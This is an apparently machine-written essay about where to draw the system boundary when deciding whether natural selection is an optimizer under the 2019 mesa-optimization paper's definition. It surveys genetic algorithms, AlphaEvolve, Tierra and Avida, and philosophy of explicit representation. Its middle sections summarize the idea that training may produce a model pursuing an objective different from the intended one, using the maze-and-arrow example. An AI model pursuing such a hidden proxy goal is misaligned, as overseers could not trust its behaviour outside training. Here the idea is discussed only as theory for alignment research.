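# Where to draw the system boundary when a fitness criterion lives in the environment

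## Natural selection, genetic algorithms and a definition of an optimizer

In both natural selection and genetic algorithms, a population changes over many rounds because some variants leave more copies of themselves than others. The two differ in what determines which variants leave more copies. A genetic algorithm is a computer program, and part of its code gives each variant a score. Organisms have no such code, and they survive and breed, or fail to, in whatever surroundings they live in. This difference matters under an influential definition from a 2019 paper on machine learning safety, which says that a system is an optimizer if it searches for options that score high on an objective it represents internally. A genetic algorithm seems to satisfy this definition, but natural selection seems to fail it, even though the same paper treats evolution as an optimizer. Perhaps natural selection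 fails only because of where people draw the system boundary, since they include the scoring code when they describe a genetic algorithm but leave out the environment when they describe an evolving population.

### Variation and selection in nature and in programs

Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection needs only three things to be true of a population. Its members vary, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others because of the way in which they differ. Suppose that a species of beetle has a brown type and a green type, that each breeds true, and that brown beetles leave on average 1.1 surviving offspring where green beetles leave 1.0. If p is the brown share of the population and w_B and w_G are the two averages, the brown share in the next generation is

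p′ = p·w_B / (p·w_B + (1 − p)·w_G).

The ratio of brown to green beetles grows by 10% each generation, so brown beetles that start as 1% of the population make up half of it after about 48 generations. The values w_B and w_G summarize many separate events in which a bird overlooks one beetle and eats another, and nothing in the forest calculates them.

Biologists use the word fitness for the expected reproductive success of an organism or type in given surroundings, and w_B and w_G are simple measures of it. Because fitness is an expected value, identical twins have the same fitness even if lightning kills one of them before it breeds. If fitness were the number of offspring an organism actually has, the statement that fitter organisms leave more offspring would be true by definition and would explain nothing. The definition includes the surroundings because a brown beetle is hard to see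 on bark but easy to see on a leaf. Writers on evolution and AI often refer to inclusive fitness, an extended measure that W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. It also counts the extra offspring that an organism's relatives have because of its help, weighted by how closely they are related to it.

John Holland and his students applied this scheme to computing in the 1960s and 1970s, when they developed genetic algorithms. To find a school timetable without clashes, for example, a programmer encodes a timetable as a string of symbols, and the program generates, say, 200 strings at random. A scoring routine, called the fitness function, counts the clashes in each timetable and gives higher scores to those with fewer. The program then copies the strings, favoring those with higher scores, splices pairs of copies together, changes an occasional symbol at random, and repeats the process with the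 new 200. After enough rounds the population usually contains good timetables, though nothing guarantees the best one. "Fitness" here means a score that the program calculates first and then uses to decide how often to copy each string, whereas the beetles reproduce without any such score, and their fitness becomes a number only when a biologist estimates it.

### The search-based definition

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, wanted to describe a particular possibility in machine learning. A training process is an optimizer, and it might produce a trained model that is itself an optimizer, with an objective of its own that differs from the one used in training. To state this they had to say what an optimizer is. Their answer, the search-based definition, is that a system is an optimizer if it searches internally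 through a space of options for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The sentence packs several conditions together, and it helps to take them apart:

1. The system runs a search, and runs it internally.
2. The search ranges over a space of options, such as possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies.
3. An objective function gives the options scores, and the search looks for options with high ones.
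4. The system explicitly represents that objective function.
5. The representation lies within the system.

The definition is fairly permissive about what counts as a search. Hubinger and colleagues include planning algorithms, which search through plans, and learning algorithms, which search through possible settings of a model's parameters. The usual learning algorithm, gradient descent, holds a single setting at a time and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that improves the score. A search in this sense therefore need not compare several candidates or involve anyone who wants to find something. The paper mentions genetic algorithms only once, alongside gradient descent, as a form of local search, and its glossary classes such local search processes as optimizers. Genetic algorithms are therefore optimizers by the paper's own account. The definition is similarly permissive about the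 space of options. For the school, the space consists of every string of the right length, and for the beetles one might take every genome that mutation and recombination could reach. On this generous reading, natural selection does search a space.

An objective function is a rule for comparing options by giving each a score. The timetable program has such a rule. For the beetles the obvious candidate is fitness, but it is less clear that fitness is a single rule if brown colouring is an advantage on one tree and not on the next, or only while brown beetles are rare.

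Natural selection seems to fail the last two conditions outright, and these are also the least developed part of the definition. The paper doesn't explain what makes a representation explicit, and its glossary drops the word "explicitly" and refers only to an internally represented objective. The paper also gives no rule for deciding where a system ends, though this probably did little harm for its own purposes, because a neural network has a fairly obvious boundary. It concedes that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, and gives this as one reason why it would be hard to tell whether a given model is one. The beetles are a harder case because their fitness depends on birds, bark and weather, and one would need to know whether any of these lie within the system.

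### Why internal structure, and not behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, on "what algorithm it is physically implementing", and that behaviour that maximizes something is not enough. They reject the simpler definition, which would count anything whose behaviour reliably makes some quantity high. Natural selection would have a good chance of meeting that definition, and no one would need to look for a representation.

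Their example is a bottle cap. A cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search and compares no options. The optimizer is the person who designed the cap by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water. An optimizer can therefore shape something for a purpose without that thing pursuing an objective itself, and this is true of many trained models. Training shapes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier does not, in general, search for anything when it labels a picture.

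There is also a more formal reason for distrusting behaviour. The paper defines a system's behavioural objective as the objective that the system appears to optimize, or more exactly the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. (Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a goal from observed actions.) The trouble is that every system has a behavioural objective. Let a* be whatever the system in fact does, and define a score by

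R(a) = 1 if a = a*, and R(a) = 0 otherwise.

Any system gets the maximum score on its own R, just as a brick is perfect at behaving like a brick. We therefore learn nothing about a system from the fact that it maximizes some function, unless we restrict which functions count. One such restriction is to require that the system itself represent the function. Someone who observes which types spread, and then defines the objective of evolution as the spread of those types, makes the same mistake by constructing another R.

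Evan Hubinger gave a further argument in a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research. He described training a model to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. One model might learn to head for the exit and another to head for green arrows. They would behave identically in training, but in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle, one would go to the exit and the other to the arrow. A researcher who wants to know which of them training is likely to produce therefore has to ask what the models look like inside and which kind of interior the training process favours. Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and that researchers can say very little about the interiors of neural networks, which might make the behavioural question easier. Hubinger agreed with both observations. He claimed only that a behavioural definition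 makes his question about training very hard to answer, not that the definition is wrong.

This is a good argument for looking inside trained models. It applies less clearly to natural selection, since nobody is trying to predict which of two hidden objectives a forest has learned. Even for trained models, the paper is cautious about the link between structure and goals. It assumes that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but says in a footnote that search may turn out to be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

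### Evolution in the 2019 paper

Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless treat evolution as an optimizer. They use it to illustrate their main distinction, between a base optimizer (the process that searches for and produces a system) and a mesa-optimizer (a product of that search which is itself an optimizer). To a first approximation, they write, evolution selects organisms according to an objective function, their inclusive genetic fitness in some environment. Most of its products, such as plants, merely carry out heuristics that selection has built into them. Human brains, however, run their own goal-directed searches, with objectives that differ from fitness, as a person's decision not to have children may show. Evolution is thus the base optimizer and brains are the mesa-optimizers.

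A footnote adds that the real situation is more complicated and that the analogy should not be expected to live up to "intense scrutiny". The paper offers it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". An analogy can tolerate a good deal of mismatch, but an existence proof shows that something is possible by exhibiting a case, and evolution can only be a case of a base optimizer producing mesa-optimizers if it really is a base optimizer. According to the glossary, a base optimizer is an optimizer, and an optimizer has an internally represented objective. So either evolution has such an objective somewhere, or the existence proof works only under a looser definition of optimizer than the paper's own. The paper does not indicate where the objective might be. It describes the human objective function as stored in the brain and says nothing comparable about fitness. Later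 passages call evolution a base optimizer without the footnote's caution, for instance when they contrast its selection of DNA strings with the direct adjustment of a network's weights.

Others have objected to this way of talking about evolution. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, for example, calls the premise that evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness a verbal shorthand that is technically incorrect. The complaint that evolution fails the 2019 paper's own definition of an optimizer is different and more awkward.

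### Fowler's challenge

Stephen Fowler made that complaint in his shortform, a page for brief posts on the discussion forum LessWrong, under the heading *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*. The comment dates from 2023 or later, since it cites a dispute of that year over the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's conjecture that the abilities of an AI system may suddenly extend to new domains while its good behaviour does not. Supporters had drawn on human evolution, and Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, had attacked the comparison. Fowler thought that the appeal to evolution had weakened Soares's case needlessly. He acknowledged that the 2019 paper counts evolution as an optimizer and argued that its definition should not apply. He labelled one of his arguments weak and the other two strong:

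- The weak argument is that evolution is just change in the frequencies of gene variants over generations, so there is no separate system that does the optimizing.
- One strong argument is that nothing in the environment explicitly represents fitness, whereas a programmer can write down the loss function on which a model trains.
- The other is that what evolution moves towards depends on the current state of the evolving population, so that evolution can go round in circles, as the throat colours of side-blotched lizards appear to do.

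The objection that there is no separate system concerns what the definition is meant to apply to. The lack of an explicit representation concerns the fourth and fifth conditions above, and the cycles raise doubt about whether there is a stable objective function to represent.

Fowler calls this argument weak, but it deserves more attention than that suggests because it bears on where to draw the system boundary. He considers the reply that the system optimizes itself, and answers that whoever says so must define the system, which will turn out to be something like the environment, or all the matter on the surface of the earth. He takes this to count against the reply, but someone might accept that definition. If the system is the population together with its surroundings, then whatever determines which beetles breed is inside the system.

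One reader answered that the differences were real but didn't matter, since no argument about AI that he knew of depended on whether evolution's objective is explicit. Fowler replied that he had explained himself badly. He was less concerned with the conclusions people draw from evolution than with the definition itself, which may not be "cutting reality at the joints" if it excludes so standard an example. The same reader suggested that the requirement of explicit representation was probably meant to exclude objectives made up after the fact, like the function R above, under which even a rock is an optimizer. By the end of the exchange, an example from game-playing programs had persuaded Fowler that evolution is less special than he had thought, but he remained fairly confident that the requirement needs changing.

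Neither of them pursued the question of where to draw the boundary. A narrow boundary encloses only the evolving population, while a wide one also encloses the environment that affects its reproduction. Natural selection has no objective inside the narrow boundary. A genetic algorithm would have none either if the boundary enclosed the 200 timetables but not the scoring routine, though hardly anyone describes the program that way. Does widening the boundary around a natural population bring in an explicitly represented objective, or only birds, bark and weather? And if the boundary does change whether something counts as an optimizer, is that a defect in the definition, or should we expect it of any definition that contains the word "within"?

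## Where the fitness criterion sits in programs and in nature

A fitness criterion is whatever determines which variants leave more copies, whether or not anything computes it as a score. The timetable program computes such a score and the beetles' forest does not, but researchers have built many evolving systems that fall between the two. Some take their scores from a person or an instrument outside the program. Others have no target and run programs that copy themselves for as long as they can get memory and processor time. Anyone who wants to draw a boundary around an evolving system first needs to know where its criterion is.

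### One generation by hand

Consider a genetic algorithm that looks for the five-bit string with the most 1s. The answer is obviously 11111, which makes it easy to follow what the program does. In Python, scoring and selection take three lines:

```
def score(s):
    return s.count("1")
parents = random.choices(population, weights=[score(s) for s in population], k=4)
```

Suppose the population is 10110, 00100, 11101 and 01000. The program calls `score` on each string and gets 3, 1, 4 and 1, for a total of 9. It then draws four parents at random, and may draw the same string more than once. Under proportional selection, the chance of drawing a string is its score divided by the total.

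| String | Score | Chance on each draw | Expected copies in four draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10110 | 3 | 3/9 | 1.33 |
| 00100 | 1 | 1/9 | 0.44 |
| 11101 | 4 | 4/9 | 1.78 |
| 01000 | 1 | 1/9 | 0.44 |

The average score in the population is 9/4, or 2.25. The expected score of a parent is (3·3 + 1·1 + 4·4 + 1·1)/9 = 3, so selection raises the average before any new string appears. The arithmetic is the same as for the brown and green beetles. Each string starts as a quarter of the population, and its expected share of the parents is that quarter times its score, divided by the average score. The program then splices parents and occasionally flips a bit. If it cuts 10110 and 11101 after the second bit and swaps the ends, it gets 10101 and 11110, and a random flip of the last bit can turn 11110 into 11111.

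The fitness criterion is in the second line, where the program counts 1s, and the third line uses the counts as weights. If a programmer changes only the "1" to "0" in the second line, the four strings score 2, 4, 1 and 4, their chances become 2/11, 4/11, 1/11 and 4/11, and the population moves towards 00000 over the generations. Toffoli (2000) points out in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* that the general-purpose part of a genetic algorithm needs no information about what the strings mean, because only the fitness function interprets them.

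The third line matters as much as the second. Suppose the programmer deletes the weights, so that every string has an equal chance, but keeps the scoring function to print a progress report. The program still scores every string, but the score no longer affects which strings leave copies. It only records how the strings are doing, and several of the systems described below keep records of this kind.

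### Scores from outside the program

The scoring code can be separate from the program that does the copying. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, evolves a population of computer programs. A language model writes the variations, which a simpler system would produce by flipping bits. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the fitness function as an evaluator "typically provided by the user". *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve calls this function on every candidate and cannot modify it.

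The target is then whatever the user's code measures, which may differ from what the user wants. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), an application of AlphaEvolve to algebraic geometry, the evaluator ran each candidate on a simulator with a finite list of test cases. A high score meant success on those cases under the evaluator's penalty terms, and the mathematicians had to interpret it that way. Scores can also be wrong. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes candidates that the evaluation function mistakenly scored highly because they returned an unexpected type of data. AlphaEvolve is a mild case of the system boundary problem because, although the engine has no target without the user's file, that file is ordinary code, as easy to find and edit as the second line of the five-bit program.

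A person can take the place of the file. In interactive evolution, the program might draw nine pictures from nine strings, ask someone to click on the two she likes best, and then copy and vary the strings that produced them. The program has a selection step but no rule for what makes a picture good. Her clicks give it a crude score, 1 for the pictures she picked and 0 for the rest, but the criterion behind them is her taste. She may be unable to put it into words, and it may change, for example when she tires of blue. Changing it deliberately would require persuading her or replacing her.

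Engineers who evolve physical circuits split the criterion between the program and the physical setup. The program loads each candidate design onto a reconfigurable chip, sends in test signals and reads the output from a meter. A formula turns the reading into a score, and the engineer can change the target by editing the formula. But the formula alone doesn't determine which design wins, because the reading also depends on the room's temperature and the chip's small flaws. The same code could rank the same designs differently on another chip, whereas the ranking of the five-bit strings depends only on the code.

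### The fitness function as narrator

Toffoli thinks that a fitness function leaves out most of what makes evolution interesting. He writes that the usual scheme shows genetic data being stored and copied, but never an organism growing or interacting with its surroundings. The fitness function stands in for these processes as a "narrator" that reports only "the drama's final actuarial statistics", meaning the births and deaths. Toffoli says that Holland brought the scheme into computing from evolutionary genetics. In biology, a fitness value only summarizes births and deaths, whereas a genetic algorithm uses it to cause them.

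His complaint is practical. An engineer who tries to evolve a camera with a fitness function that rewards only working cameras gets no guidance until one appears. The engineer therefore has to reward intermediate steps, such as a lens or a light-tight box, in a suitable order, and by then has put much of the design into the fitness function. Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, cite a similar case from 1996, in which Zaera, Cliff and Bruten tried and failed to evolve artificial fish that swim in schools. They blamed the difficulty of writing an evaluation function that captures schooling, a task they thought could be at least as hard as designing the fish's controller by hand. They also suspected that their simulated world was too simple for schooling to arise, so the fitness function may not have been the only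 cause of the failure.

Natural evolution never had to meet a specification. In Toffoli's example, evolution did not have to make the cheetah fast, since stealth or a different metabolism might have served as well. One can say that the design was "for speed" only afterwards. Yet Toffoli calls long-term inclusive fitness the "genuine objective function" of evolution. He criticizes engineers for replacing an organism's world with a function, but then uses the language of functions for the world itself. Fowler's challenge puts that usage in doubt.

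### Bonuses for self-copying programs

Norman Packard, who built some of the first simulations without a fitness function, distinguished extrinsic from intrinsic adaptation in 1989, and Channon and Damper quote him. In extrinsic adaptation, a "specified fitness function" governs evolution. In intrinsic adaptation, evolution happens "automatically" through the dynamics of many interacting parts. Channon and Damper prefer the terms artificial and natural selection, and apply them to simulations as well as to living things. Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, adds that scarcity drives the intrinsic kind. When individuals need memory or processor time to copy themselves and there isn't enough for all of them, those that get more of it leave more copies. Taylor classes programs that evolve against one another in a contest with fixed rules as somewhere between extrinsic and intrinsic.

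The two kinds can mix, as they do in Avida. *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* (Adami and Brown, 1994) describes a grid in which each cell holds a short program that can copy itself. When a program finishes a copy, the copy replaces the oldest program in the immediate neighbourhood. Random mutations supply variation. The simulator runs the programs in turn for small slices of processor time, so a program with longer slices can copy itself faster.

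Adami and Brown rewarded programs with extra processor time for progress towards adding two numbers. The average time slice was 30 units. A program received a bonus of 7 units for each instruction that read or wrote a number, 30 for echoing a number unchanged and 100 for writing the sum of two numbers it had read, with each bonus available up to three times. Because the simulator held the average slice constant, one program's bonus reduced the processor time left for the others. They carried out 640 runs at various mutation rates, starting from programs that could only copy themselves. At favourable rates, programs that could add evolved in every run before its scheduled end.

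The list of bonuses is a target that the experimenter can rewrite. In later versions of Avida this takes no programming, because the list is kept in a configuration file. But a bonus only gives a program more running time, and a program that adds perfectly still leaves no descendants if a mutation has destroyed its copying code. A program's copying success therefore depends partly on the computed score and otherwise on its own code and its neighbours.

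Writers on artificial life classify Avida differently for this reason. Taylor lists it among the systems that have no predefined goal, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) says that it adds a concept of fitness to a scheme that lacked one. The second description is right for the adding experiment, which had a goal. Taylor's would fit if an experimenter emptied the list of bonuses, so a single edit can move Avida from one class to the other.

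### Tierra

Tierra, the simulator that inspired Avida, has no list of tasks. Its creator, the biologist Thomas Ray, objected to how most simulations of evolution worked. Ray (1991) explains in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that the evolving strings in these simulations cannot copy themselves. The simulator copies them by criteria that its designer chose, so the organisms "are not free to invent their own fitness functions". The five-bit strings are an example, since they do nothing while the program scores and copies them.

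In Tierra, Ray set aside memory for about 60,000 instructions and put in one hand-written program of 80 instructions, the ancestor. The ancestor works out its own length, requests a block of memory of that size, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and releases the copy as a separate program. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813. Copying errors and random bit flips produce variants. Once about 375 programs fill 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, mainly the oldest, although programs that cause errors move up its queue. Another routine, the slicer, gives each program some processor time in turn. Programs that copy themselves quickly and avoid errors leave more descendants, but no part of Tierra calculates which programs these are.

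Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. A single flipped bit is enough to produce one kind, by making a program measure its length as 45 instructions and copy only those. The resulting program has no copying code, so it runs a neighbour's. Ray later found programs that resisted the parasites and others that captured the parasites' processor time to copy themselves, though no one had described any of the three kinds as a goal.

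Tierra does have a setting that changes the direction of selection. In Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the slicer can give a program of length L a slice proportional to L^p, where the experimenter chooses the power p. The ancestor executes about ten instructions for every instruction it copies. If that ratio holds for other programs too, then

slices needed per copy ∝ L / L^p = L^(1−p).

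With p = 0, every program gets the same slice, and a program of 40 instructions needs half as many slices as one of 80. With p = 1, length makes no difference, and with p above 1, longer programs have the advantage. In one run that favoured length, Ray found programs of more than 23,000 instructions. The experimenter can make long programs spread instead of short ones by changing p, even though Tierra doesn't score programs on length and the formula for the slices doesn't include descendants.

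Ray's design shaped the outcome in other ways. Channon and Damper say that the reaper imposes "a degree of artificial selection", since it deletes programs by rules that Ray chose. They also show that changing two bits in the ancestor is enough to produce a parasite and a host that resists it, and conclude that these results owe a great deal to the way Tierra's language lets programs find code by matching short patterns. Taylor also thinks that parasites appeared because Ray's design made them very easy to find. These criticisms mainly concern how creative Tierra is, and they don't reveal a hidden fitness function, but they show that a designer can influence which programs spread without writing down a target.

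### Agents that need food

Packard's own models use food instead of processor time. *Dynamics of the Environment for Adaptation in Static Resource Models* (Bedau 2001) describes a version in which agents live on a grid whose edges wrap around. Each agent senses whether there is food on its own site and the four next to it, so it can encounter 2^5 = 32 situations. Its genome is a table that assigns one of 121 movements to each situation, which allows 121^32, or about 10^66, genomes. At every step the agent moves, eats what it finds, and loses a fixed amount of food plus an amount that grows with the distance it moved. It dies if its food runs out. If its food exceeds a threshold, it has a child, which gets half the food and a copy of the table with about one random change. Bedau, following Packard, stresses that the model has "no a priori fitness function".

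Bedau arranged the food in two ways. One world had 100 blocks of three by three sites, and the other had a single block of 30 by 30. Both had 900 food sites and supplied food at the same rate. On the small blocks, agents evolved to jump round a cycle of sites. A cycle of n sites has room for at most n − 1 agents, because the first to move needs an empty site to jump to, so blocks with longer cycles held more agents and sent out more migrants. In a typical run, the cycles that spread across the blocks had two sites at first, then three, five and six. On the large block, several strategies for patrolling the edges coexisted until one that wandered at random through the middle drove them all extinct. The random strategy fails on a small block. Bedau changed which strategy won by rearranging the food, without specifying what counted as a good strategy.

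There is some reason to call the food store a score, because the program checks this number for each agent and lets the agent reproduce when it is high enough. But the store records what an agent has eaten and spent so far, and the program never rates a genome. Two agents with identical genomes can have very different stores, whereas in the five-bit program identical strings always get the same score. Channon and Damper come close to calling such a number a score when they discuss a similar system from 1987, by Sannier and Goodman, in which each individual has a "strength" that rises when it eats. They equate strength with fitness and treat it as the artificial part of the selection.

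Researchers measure success in these models for their own use. Bedau and Seymour (1994), in *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution*, estimated a population's fitness from the amount of food it had left uneaten, a number that had no effect on who reproduced. To check that selection was at work, they also ran a version in which agents inherited their tables as usual but moved at random. Mutation rates drifted up and down in that version, but when the tables controlled behaviour, the rates settled mostly between 0.001 and 0.01 and the agents became better at extracting food. Selection was evidently strong in this model, although nothing in it scored the genomes.

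Some simulations start with a fitness function and later drop it. In Larry Yaeger's PolyWorld, a simulated world of creatures with small neural networks, a makeshift fitness function chooses the parents only until the population can keep up its numbers by mating. Channon and Damper report that some of Yaeger's initial populations could sustain themselves this way from the start, while other runs never reached that stage.

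### Replicators from random code

Avida and Tierra both begin with a hand-written program that copies itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead started with a "soup" of 2^17 (131,072) programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in an extended version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, including some that copy a byte from one place to another. In each round, or epoch, the simulator joins random pairs of programs end to end, runs each pair as a single program for a limited number of steps, then cuts the result in half and returns the halves to the soup. The simulator never adds or removes programs, so code can spread only by overwriting other code.

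In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying code took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers by measuring the soup's compressed size, which is small when the soup is full of copies. Takeovers were about as common when they switched off random mutation. Only 3 in 1,000 runs of 128 epochs produced a takeover, which suggests that the replicators were seldom there from the start. When the researchers planted one working replicator in the soup, it led to a takeover within 128 epochs only 22% of the time, because a replicator can easily meet a program that destroys it before it leaves any copies.

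The programming language made a large difference. With a version of another language, Forth, almost every run had a takeover within 1,000 epochs. With SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the researchers never saw one, although replicators they wrote by hand and planted in the soup often spread quickly. The language acts as the laws of nature and stays fixed while the programs change. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with Nils Barricelli's earlier numerical organisms, in which the experimenter defines the rules of interaction. An experimenter can also rewrite the language in *Computational Life*, but no line of it specifies which programs should spread.

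Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the first paper, cast doubt on this in *BFF*. They built a detector for single replicators, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. The interacting soup went through about 5 million programs on average before the first replicator appeared. Purely random strings took about 29 million, but random strings with a higher proportion of instructions took only 450,000, and a slightly better recipe reduced this to 94,000. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, but replicators need it to spread, because they spread by overwriting other programs.

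This correction doesn't change the main point, because a fitness criterion concerns which variants spread, not how they first arise. The detector also provides an example of a score that is only a record, since the soup would evolve in the same way without it. The detector runs a program against random partners, scores it from 0 to 64 for how faithfully it copies itself, and counts any program that scores 48 or more as a replicator.

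### From a line of code to a forest

The beetles are at the far end of this range. A forester who fells the trees with dark bark may give green beetles the advantage, much as Bedau favoured a different strategy by moving the food. But the forester has to change the forest itself, because there is no separate description of a good beetle to edit. Humphrys, in *Computational Evolution*, describes a similar contrast within computing, between a genetic algorithm that sets a "fair test" and an artificial world where the programmer writes only "laws of physics". He invites readers to find the flaw in a simple set of such laws, under which creatures need energy to reproduce and every action uses energy. A successful creature might do nothing at all, which is not what the programmer intended.

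A case's place in this range does not depend simply on whether it involves computers or living things. A breeder who lets only green beetles mate applies an extrinsic criterion to real organisms, while Tierra and the simulations in *Computational Life* run on computers without a scored target. A single ordering also cannot capture every difference between cases. The person choosing pictures, for example, supplies a score, but nobody can read the criterion behind it. The two ends of the range are still clear, because one short expression in the five-bit program determines each string's chance of leaving copies, whereas nothing in the forest assigns the beetles a score.

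| System | What settles copying success | Does a score guide the copying? | What one can edit to change the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-bit genetic algorithm | The count of 1s, plus chance | Yes, from the program's own code | One line |
| AlphaEvolve | The user's evaluation function | Yes, from the user's code | The user's file |
| Evolved circuit | The behaviour of a real chip under test | Yes, from a meter reading and a formula | The formula, though the chip also affects the ranking |
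| Person choosing pictures | The person's taste | Only her clicks | Nothing in the program |
| Avida | Speed of self-copying, which bonuses increase | In part, through processor time | The list of tasks and bonuses |
| Tierra | Competition for memory and processor time | No | No stated target, but settings such as the slicer power shift selection |
| Packard's models | Finding enough food to reproduce | No, though the program tracks each agent's food | No stated target, but the layout of the food shifts selection |
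| *Computational Life* | Overwriting other programs and surviving them | No | No stated target, but the programming language affects what can spread |
| Beetles in a forest | Birds, bark, weather and other beetles | No | Nothing short of the forest or the beetles themselves |

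## What it takes for an objective to be explicitly represented

The five-bit program has a line that counts 1s, which is the obvious place to locate its objective. But some procedures that look like optimizers have no such line. Hubinger and colleagues do not fully explain "explicitly represented", but they remark that a trained model's own objective is the one "actively being used" in its optimization algorithm. This suggests that use matters, but a process can use information in many ways. Philosophers of mind have argued since at least the 1980s about which of these ways involve explicit representation, mostly using brains and chess programs as examples.

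### Executing a rule without representing it

Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description predicted the rival's play well, although no symbol in the program meant that. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) uses the story to examine how a system can have information that it does not represent.

Suppose a chess program contains an instruction to bring out the queen early in the game, presumably because the programmer thought this was good chess. Cummins argues that the running system executes this rule without representing it, as a rubber band stretches when pulled. The system does represent the positions of the pieces, because it builds and consults a record of the board. If the program's text is stored on a disk, that text is a representation for the interpreter, the separate program that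 reads and carries out the instructions. If engineers build the same instructions into the wiring, nothing in the machine represents them.

The order of a program's steps can also carry information. A chess program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare at the start of a game, the program will turn to the queen too early, though no instruction refers to moving the queen early.

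The information may instead depend on the surroundings. A chess program's tactics for controlling the centre may be so poor that good opponents regularly force it to bring out its queen to protect its knights. Cummins compares this case to directions to his house that mention only left and right turns and the number of intersections to pass. The directions specify where the house is, but nobody can work out its location without following them, either on the streets or on a detailed map.

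Cummins holds that whether information is explicit depends on which representations exist while the system runs and how the system uses them. To count as knowledge or belief, a representation must also be available as a premise in reasoning and open to correction by evidence. An objective can be explicitly represented without meeting these two extra conditions. A genetic algorithm, for example, doesn't reason about whether it should be counting 1s.

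### Calculators and cube roots

*Styles of Mental Representation* (Dennett, 1982), as summarized in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016), distinguishes explicit, implicit, and tacit representation. An explicit representation is a physical object in the system that has a meaning under some scheme of interpretation and that the system can interpret and use. An implicit representation is anything that follows logically from explicit ones, so a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator. It gives 4 for 2 + 2 without storing or looking up any rule of arithmetic, because engineers designed its circuits to conform to the rules. Spitzer adds that if a calculator found its answers in a stored table, the table's entries would be explicit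 representations.

In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh explains explicitness in terms of the work it takes to get at information. He describes computation as making implicit information explicit. Someone who works out that ∛125 is 5 starts with a description that is not explicitly about 5 and ends with one that is.

*Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) describes Kirsh's argument in more detail. Written words have a definite location, keep their meaning when moved, mean something definite, and are immediately intelligible to people who know the language. Kirsh warned against simply assuming that mental representations share these properties, and set conditions on processing instead. A system must be able to separate symbols from one another easily, identify each one trivially, and read it in constant time, meaning a time that does not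 grow with the size of the problem. What a symbol explicitly encodes then depends on the processes it sets off within that time.

Steiner places Kirsh between two camps. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn held that a system explicitly represents something only if it contains a distinct physical symbol for it. Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin held that the system only has to be able to access the information easily and use it in various ways. Steiner objects that Clark and Clapin's view confuses information a system could use with information it is using now, and excludes representations that only one specialized part of the visual system can access. On Steiner's account, a system explicitly represents something at a given moment if a distinct physical structure then has the function of carrying that content. The structure may be spread over many neurons and share some of them with other structures,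 but no two contents can have exactly the same structure. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also seeks a middle position, which keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

### Four tests for an objective

These accounts disagree, but they suggest what to look for in a system that supposedly represents an objective. The following four tests are a synthesis, and none of these writers proposes them as a set:

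1. Location: some distinguishable part of the system carries the objective, even if that part is spread out or shares pieces with others.
2. Use: the process that selects among options draws on this part, as standing for the objective, when it selects.
3. Change: if someone alters this part and nothing else, the process selects for something different, namely whatever the altered part now stands for.
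4. Error: the part can be wrong about what it stands for, by some standard other than what the process in fact selects.

The location test follows Steiner's definition. Fodor and Pylyshyn would want a stricter test, and Clark and Clapin would reject this one. Steiner thinks Kirsh still required distinct physical presence but gave more weight to access. The use test has the widest support. Cummins treats use as part of what makes information explicit, Dennett's explicit representations are ones a system can interpret and use, and Hubinger and colleagues speak of an objective in active use.

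The change test comes from Fowler's exchange on LessWrong. His correspondent asked whether the training of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, counts as optimization. Fowler replied that checkmate is a function of the position on the board and that the system represents checkmate as a set of conditions, so one can point to the representation and alter it by changing certain bits. None of the philosophers states such a test, though it is a natural way to check for use. The test requires the new target to match the altered part because almost any damage to a program changes what it selects. Corrupting the random number generator in the five-bit program, for example, may well change which strings spread, but the generator does not represent an objective.

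The error test is the least secure of the four. Fire reliably causes smoke, yet smoke doesn't represent fire. Spitzer uses this example to introduce Fred Dretske's view that a representation must have the function of carrying information, which it can fail to perform. But Cummins allows information to be false even when nothing represents it. If his directions lead a guest to the bus depot, the guest can fairly complain of wrong information, although the directions never mention an address. The possibility of error therefore helps distinguish representations from mere effects, but it helps much less in distinguishing explicit representations from tacit ones.

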